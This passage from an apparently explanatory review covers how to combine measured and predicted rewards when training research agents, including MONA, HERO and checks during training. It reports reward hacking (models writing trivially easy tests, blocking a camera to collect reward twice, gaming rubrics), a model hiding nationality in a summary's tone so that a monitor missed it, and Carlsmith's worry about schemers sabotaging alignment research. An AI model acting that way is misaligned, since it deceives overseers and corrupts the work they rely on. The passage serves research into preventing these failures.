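An agent that wants its research to be influential in 2040 has a reason to care whether anyone retrains it in 2027, unlike an agent that only wants a high score for its present proposal. Carlsmith doesn't think that long-run goals always lead to scheming, but he considers schemers the most worrying kind of model, partly because of what they might do as alignment researchers. An agent that wants a high score would produce safety research that looks as good as possible but could be full of errors. A schemer might produce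 research designed to fail in ways that help AI systems take power. A judge that does no better than chance on *TASTE* could easily miss both the errors and the sabotage.

Developers could wait two years, look up the real citations, and correct the rewards on old proposals. Carlsmith warns that editing past rewards can accidentally lengthen the episode. An agent that cared about its reward would then have a reason to influence events for the whole two years. Lin and colleagues' calibration runs don't create this incentive in the same way, because they changed the scores of later proposals, not the earlier rewards.

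Training on execution rewards can also involve long episodes. If an agent works on a project for a week and is rewarded for the final result, training directly favours plans that increase that reward at the end of the week, including plans to influence how its work will be scored.

### Approval in place of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to discourage such plans. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for rewards that arrive later. In MONA each step gets credit only for its own reward, part of which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be:

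$$\text{reward for a step} = \text{immediate reward} + \text{approval}$$

The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the step led to. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose a research agent chooses a validation set, then trains a model and tests it on that set. The overseer gives a fair set an approval of 0.9 and an easy set 0.7, but the model later scores 0.5 on the fair set and 0.8 on the easy one. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from both steps, so it favors the easy set by 1.5 to 1.4. MONA uses only the approval when it updates the choice of validation set, so it favors the fair set by 0.9 to 0.7. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice that the easy set is a trick, as long as it seems slightly less sensible to them.

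An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues has almost this structure. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, earned reward if the tests were valid and correct, and then more if its program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests so simple that a bad program could pass them. Its measured reward was higher than under MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

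In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide on the application from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, where a monitor didn't detect it. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality. In a third experiment, set in a simple grid world, the agent with a longer horizon learned to block a camera so that it could collect its reward twice, and the MONA agent didn't.

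The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The summaries again signalled nationality, because the frozen model responded to their tone.

This gives developers a reason to consider predicted rewards even for tasks that pass all four questions. If an agent's early steps can corrupt the final measurement, judging each step as it happens may be safer than relying on the measured result. This is also an argument against calibration runs, which feed measured outcomes back into the reward. If the agent could corrupt those outcomes, calibration would train the predictor to reward the steps that corrupted them. In LM2LM the danger was probably small, because the proposer made only one proposal and had no part in measuring the loss.

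MONA doesn't protect against tricks that take only one step, such as writing an abstract to score well with a citation predictor. It therefore wouldn't help with Scientific Thinker, whose training already rewarded a single step without observing any outcome. MONA also prevents an agent from learning strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which looked like a blunder to top Go players until later in the game. Similarly, some of the best research experiments look pointless to most experts beforehand. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

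None of their three settings involved a research agent. The teams that trained research agents on predicted impact, predicted results or measured results did not test whether their agents had acquired goals that extend beyond the episode. So far, only arguments and results from much simpler tasks support both the worry and the remedy.

Parts of this look testable. Developers could give an agent a project in which it chooses its own validation data, train one copy with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, and compare both on data that neither has seen. To find out what an agent learns from predicted-impact rewards, they could tell a trained agent about a known flaw in its judge, such as a bias toward famous names, and ask for the idea most likely to matter in twenty years. If the agent kept adding famous names, it would seem to have learned to score well with the judge. If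 it stopped, the result would be harder to interpret, because the agent might have learned to pursue long-term impact or might just be following the new instruction.

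## How to weigh measured and predicted rewards

GRPO uses one reward per rollout, so developers who have both a measured score and a predicted one must combine them. The right method depends mostly on whether the two scores estimate the same quantity.

In an invented example, a policy proposes four changes to the recipe whose small model solves 45% of mathematics problems. Developers run all four and also ask a judge how important each idea will prove, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three columns combine the scores in different ways:

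| Idea | Measured accuracy | Predicted importance | Equal-weight sum | Gate | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: crashes | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B: runs but improves nothing | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 1.08 |
| C: small improvement | 0.47 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 2.06 |
| D: larger improvement | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 2.02 |

The gate sets the reward to the predicted importance if the program runs and to zero if it crashes. The tiers give 0 points for a crash, 1 for running and 2 for beating the old recipe, plus a tenth of the predicted importance. D would score highest on measured accuracy alone, but B scores highest under the sum and the gate, and C scores highest under the tiers.

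### Weighted sums

The simplest scheme is a weighted average:

$$\text{reward} = w \times \text{measured} + (1-w) \times \text{predicted}$$

In the table, $w$ is 0.5, and the program that crashed gets a higher reward than the best recipe. Raising $w$ to 0.9 puts the crash last, but B, C and D then score 0.485, 0.483 and 0.470, so they stay in the judge's order. Their accuracies differ by at most 0.05 and their predicted importance by up to 0.6, so the judge's scores still determine the order with only a tenth of the weight. Developers can avoid this by first dividing each score by its typical spread within a group. But if the measured differences are mostly luck, this also magnifies the luck.

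Developers usually choose the weight by trial and error. *ExTra* (2026) adds a bonus for novel solutions to the reward for correct answers on reasoning problems. A weight of 1 on the bonus improved results, and a weight of 5 made them much worse. Developers who reward predicted importance can't tune its weight this way because they have no correct answers to test against, as the *ExTra* experimenters did.

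Some 2026 systems that train models to propose research combine several scores, but they don't combine a measured gain with predicted impact. One variant in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) averages a score for the agent's intermediate steps and a score for its final proposal, weighting them equally. *COGTRL* (2026) grades the steps of a proposed method from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including feasibility and "impact potential". For Faraday, Falck and colleagues considered rewards derived from existing benchmarks but chose an LLM judge alone, partly because building such benchmarks takes so much human labour.

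### Gates

A gate lets the prediction count only if the run meets some condition:

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} \text{predicted score} & \text{if the run is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gate stops the policy from earning any reward for an impressive idea that crashes. Among ideas that pass the gate, the predictor alone determines the reward, which is why B ranks first in the table. A gate that only checks for crashes also encourages safe changes, as in the nanoGPT experiments.

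*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses a stricter gate for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. An agent earns the usual reward for a correct answer, and only then can it earn a weighted bonus for how well its evidence satisfies a rubric. Among weights from 0 to 0.5, performance peaked at 0.3. Even with the gate, agents learned to game the rubric when the experimenters removed a check that the pieces of evidence connect to the answer. They satisfied isolated rubric items with irrelevant findings, and performance fell.

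Multiplying the scores is a softer version of the same idea. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, train a planner that writes reasoning for a second model, the executor, whose parameters stay fixed. The executor then writes the program or answer. The planner's reward is

$$0.5 \times \text{result} + 0.5 \times \text{judged quality} \times \text{measured uplift}$$

The result is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The uplift is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. If the answer passes with reasoning that a reward model rates 0.8 and that raises the success rate from 40% to 70%, the planner's reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.62. Because the rating is multiplied by the uplift, reasoning that reads well but doesn't raise the success rate adds nothing to the reward.

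Across three models, a reward combining judged quality with measured uplift beat training on results alone by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points on programming and 0.8 to 4.5 on mathematics. The comparison doesn't show how much judged quality contributed, because the uplift is a second measurement, taken over repeated attempts, and could account for some of the improvement. A research agent could similarly earn predicted importance multiplied by measured gain, so that an important idea that doesn't work earns nothing.

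### Tiers, and the HERO experiments

In a tiered reward, the measured outcome decides which group a rollout belongs to, and the prediction only ranks rollouts within that group. The best evidence for this approach comes from mathematics, not research agents. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes HERO, which combines a program that checks final answers with a reward model that scores whole solutions.

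Each has a different weakness. On a set of answers that are hard to check, one of the checking programs never accepted a wrong answer but recognised only 68% of the right ones. The reward model, with its threshold set to recognise 74% of right answers, also accepted 24% of wrong ones. HERO therefore uses

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha q & \text{if the checker rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta q & \text{if the checker accepts it} \end{cases}$$

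where $q$ runs from 0 for the solution the reward model likes least in that tier to 1 for the one it likes most. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.05, rejected answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. However much the reward model likes a rejected answer, it can't lift it above an accepted one.

Tao and colleagues also tried plain weighted sums, giving the checker a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The table shows accuracy for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on easily checked problems:

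| Reward | Four easily checked tests (average) | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Checker only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Best weighted sum | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The best sum barely beat the checker alone, and the other two did worse in both columns. Tao and colleagues explain that in a sum, the reward model's errors make right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, and the policy can learn to exploit those errors. HERO beat the best sum by 3.3 points on the easily checked tests and 11.8 on HardVerify-Math. HardVerify-Math has only 250 problems, but a difference of about 30 problems is unlikely to be luck.

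Much of the gain came from ranking the rejected answers. Without this ranking, GRPO gets no training signal when every answer in a group is rejected. Ranking the rejected answers while treating all accepted answers as equal raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easily checked tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the harder ones.

Limiting the reward model's score to ±0.05 doesn't always keep its influence small. If every answer in a group fails and the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, tiny differences in that score become full-sized advantages and determine the whole update. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that work with text and images, omits the division because it would amplify the slight variation in its LLM judge's repeated verdicts.

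HERO multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues credit this weighting with raising accuracy on the harder problems from 69.4% to 73.2%. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which would cancel the weight, so the weighting can only help in a version of GRPO without that division.

HERO gained less when the checker was unreliable. After training on problems that the checker handles badly, HERO scored 59.0% on HardVerify-Math, against 59.2% for the reward model alone. This is a reason for caution in research, where measured outcomes are often noisy. An idea that gains 0.1 points by luck would land in the top tier and outrank every idea that just missed that tier. Developers could require an improvement larger than the variation between repeated runs. The tiers would still ignore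 the size of the improvement, as they do with C and D.

### Predictions that choose what to run

Another option is to have the policy write many proposals, use the predictor only to choose which ones to run, and base the reward only on measured results. An overrated proposal then only wastes a run, but an underrated one isn't run, so the policy never learns that it was good.

The evidence comes from searches that leave the agent's parameters unchanged. Foster and colleagues had an agent write 15 candidates at each step and a language model choose one in a knockout tournament. On a benchmark where 1 matches the best published result, the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711. It reached 0.729 when the predictor could also run small pilot experiments, whose time counted towards the agent's 24 hours. Running all 15 and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748, not counting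 the time for the extra runs. The predictor therefore achieved about 40% of the gain from running all 15, or about 70% when it could run pilot experiments.

To give underrated programs a chance, one version of *MLE-World* adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{priority} = \text{predicted relative gain} + \beta \times \text{uncertainty}$$

Suppose the best score so far is 0.80 and $\beta$ is 0.1. A program predicted to score 0.84 with an uncertainty of 0.05 gets a priority of 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055. A second program, predicted to score 0.82 with an uncertainty of 0.40, gets 0.025 + 0.04 = 0.065, so the agent picks it. The uncertainty here is the predicted chance that a program expected to finish will fail. Predicted scores tend to be less accurate when this chance is high, but rewarding uncertainty also favours programs that may crash.

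*MLE-World* then decides whether to run the chosen program. It uses separate confidence thresholds for predicted successes and predicted failures, because a program that crashes usually does so within seconds, while a successful one trains to completion. It never runs a program predicted to exceed the time limit.

### Averaging a measurement and a prediction

If a measurement and a prediction estimate the same quantity, statistics can supply the weights. Suppose one run of a proposal measures a gain of 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between repeated runs. A predictor estimates the same gain at 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0. If neither estimate is biased and their errors are independent, the most precise weighted average weights each by one divided by its variance:

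$$w = \frac{1/0.5^2}{1/0.5^2 + 1/1.0^2} = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8$$

The combined estimate is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The prediction reduced the uncertainty a little, but a second run would have reduced the standard deviation to 0.35. In this example, a prediction contains as much information as a quarter of a run and is still worth making for a few cents.

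This weighting assumes that the predictor is unbiased, which fails in training. If the predictor is 2.0 too high on average, the combined estimate is 0.4 too high. That would be harmless if every proposal in a GRPO group had both scores, because subtracting the group mean removes a shared error. But if developers run only some of the proposals, the rest are still 2.0 too high, so each proposal that was run loses 1.6 points of reward relative to those that weren't. Developers should therefore run all the proposals in a group or none, or correct the predictions first.

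### Correcting many predictions with a few runs

A random sample of runs can reveal a predictor's average error. Suppose 100 proposals have a mean predicted gain of 2.0. Developers run ten at random, and these ten have a mean predicted gain of 2.3 and a mean measured gain of 0.8. The corrected mean for all 100 is

$$2.0 + (0.8 - 2.3) = 0.5$$

The corrected mean is lower than the measured 0.8 because the sample happened to contain proposals that the predictor rated above average. The correction is worthwhile if the predictor's errors vary less than the gains. Otherwise, the measured mean is better. If the ten errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, the corrected mean still has a standard error of about 0.3.

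Developers can use the estimate to check whether the policy is improving, but it doesn't improve the reward, because subtracting 1.5 from every prediction leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. To affect training, developers have to find out which kinds of proposals the predictor overrates. They could, for instance, estimate separate corrections for changes to the learning rate and the batch size, which would require separate runs for each.

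Running only the top-rated proposals makes the formula's estimate too low. Proposals reach the top partly because they are good and partly because the predictor overrates them, so their errors are larger than usual. Suppose the ten highest-rated proposals average 4.0 predicted and 1.2 measured. Applying their average error of −2.8 to all 100 proposals would give a mean of −0.8, whereas the estimate from the random sample was 0.5.

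Even so, running the top-rated proposals may produce a better policy, because it tests the kind that training is about to make more common. Lin and colleagues got better results this way, though partly by luck. They could use a biased sample because they added the results to the predictor's prompt as individual examples instead of estimating an average. Developers who also want to estimate the average error could run mostly top-rated proposals and a few random ones, and use only the random ones for the estimate.

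The clearest ablation with a research agent comes from Yang and colleagues. Besides using real runs of about 10% of groups to adjust the predicted scores, they give the executed groups more weight:

$$\text{weight} = 1 + \frac{\text{current mean squared error}}{\text{mean squared error after warm-up}}$$

Groups with predicted rewards have a weight of 1. This applies inverse-variance weighting between groups, so no proposal's reward is an average of a measurement and a prediction. The table shows average leaderboard percentiles on two sets of Kaggle-style tasks:

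| Training | 4B agent, MLE-Dojo | 4B agent, DSBench | 9B agent, MLE-Dojo | 9B agent, DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 15.2 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Mixture, no corrections | 13.5 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Mixture with weights | 14.9 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| Mixture with adjusted scores | 15.7 | 28.1 | 19.4 | 31.7 |
| Mixture with both | 16.4 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

As with HERO, simply mixing the two signals did poorly, scoring below real runs alone in every column. Adjusting the scores helped more than weighting the groups. A possible explanation, from Yang and colleagues' theory, is that smaller training steps reduce the effect of noise, but no step size or amount of training removes a bias.

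Yang and colleagues argue that if the predictor becomes unreliable, the weights shift training back towards real runs, but this shift is slow. After warm-up, executed groups have a weight of 2, so the 10% of groups that are executed get about 18% of the total weight. If the squared error doubles, their share rises only to 25%, and the error would have to grow eightfold for their share to reach half. Before that point, a predictor that has started to rank proposals backwards could do a lot of damage to training.

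### Benchmark gains and predicted citations

None of this arithmetic works for combining a measured benchmark gain with a predicted citation count, because they are different quantities. Inverse-variance weights, for example, depend only on how precisely each number is known. If developers ran an experiment 100 times, the formula would give almost all the weight to the benchmark gain, even though repeating the experiment doesn't make accuracy matter more than influence.

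The weight is therefore a value judgement. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. Idea X scores 0.9 for its benchmark gain and 0.3 for predicted impact, while idea Y scores 0.4 and 0.7:

| Weight on the benchmark | Idea X | Idea Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.49 | X |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.61 | Y |

The ranking changes at a weight of about 0.44. No experiment can show whether the weight should be above or below that, because people who agree on all four scores can still disagree about the purpose of research.

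Gates, tiers and products also contain value judgements, but less visible ones. With tiers, any improvement on the benchmark outweighs any difference in predicted impact. Multiplying the scores gives X 0.27 and Y 0.28, and treats doubling the impact as worth as much as doubling the gain.

Developers who want to reward only impact can avoid choosing a weight by running the experiment and then showing the judge the real result. Tong and colleagues' judge reads abstracts that report invented successes, so it can't account for whether an idea works. If the abstract reported the measured gain instead, a failed idea would probably score lower, while a modest gain on an important problem could still score well. The reward would still be a prediction of importance, with all the problems of learning from citations, and developers would have to run an experiment for every idea.

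### Checks during training

A combined reward can rise while what it is meant to measure gets worse, so developers should record its parts separately. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with only the reward model, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to nearly zero by step 150.

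When rewards come from predicted results, developers can run a few of the policy's latest proposals and compare the measured rewards with the predictions. A growing gap suggests that the policy is finding proposals that the predictor overrates.

However, the gap can widen too late to give early warning. In Lin and colleagues' run with fixed records, the gap began to rise sharply only after step 64. By then, the predictor was barely better than chance at judging whether a proposal was above or below its group's average (52%, down from 78% at step 16). It is therefore important to check the ranking too, by running at least two proposals from the same prompt and seeing whether the predictor put them in the right order.

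Lin and colleagues also scored how closely the predicted advantages matched the real ones. The score is 1 when the two are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exactly opposed. It gives more weight to large advantages, which affect the policy most. The score fell from 0.69 to −0.42 over the run with fixed records, but stayed between 0.50 and 0.71 with calibration runs.

Such checks can require more runs than the training itself. Lin and colleagues executed up to 240 proposals at each checkpoint for this analysis, while the main version of LM2LM used 200 real runs in total. A smaller check might run two proposals for each of 20 prompts. If the predictor ordered 70% of those pairs correctly, the figure would be uncertain by about 20 points either way. A check of that size could detect a drop to 37%, but not a drop to 60%.

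Diversity is much easier to monitor because measuring it requires no experiment runs. Developers can sort proposals into families of methods, as Zou and colleagues did, and track the largest family's share. If one kind of change suddenly becomes more common, that is a good reason to test it. A handful of experiments would probably have exposed the harmful NanoChat batch-size change in the run with fixed records. It also helps to track the best measured result in each batch, because Si and colleagues saw the average reward rise while the best reward stayed flat.

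Another easy check is whether the reward correlates with superficial features. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which trains agents to find research gaps and propose ideas, reports almost no correlation between reward and length (−0.024), number of turns (−0.031) or number of papers read (−0.017). This rules out some simple ways to game the reward, but the reward could still favor fashionable topics.

When the reward is predicted importance, developers can't use a fresh run to measure the gap or the ranking accuracy. They can still ask experts to compare ideas from different stages of training without telling them which came later. If the reward keeps rising but the experts see no improvement, it would be sensible to stop training and return to an earlier checkpoint.
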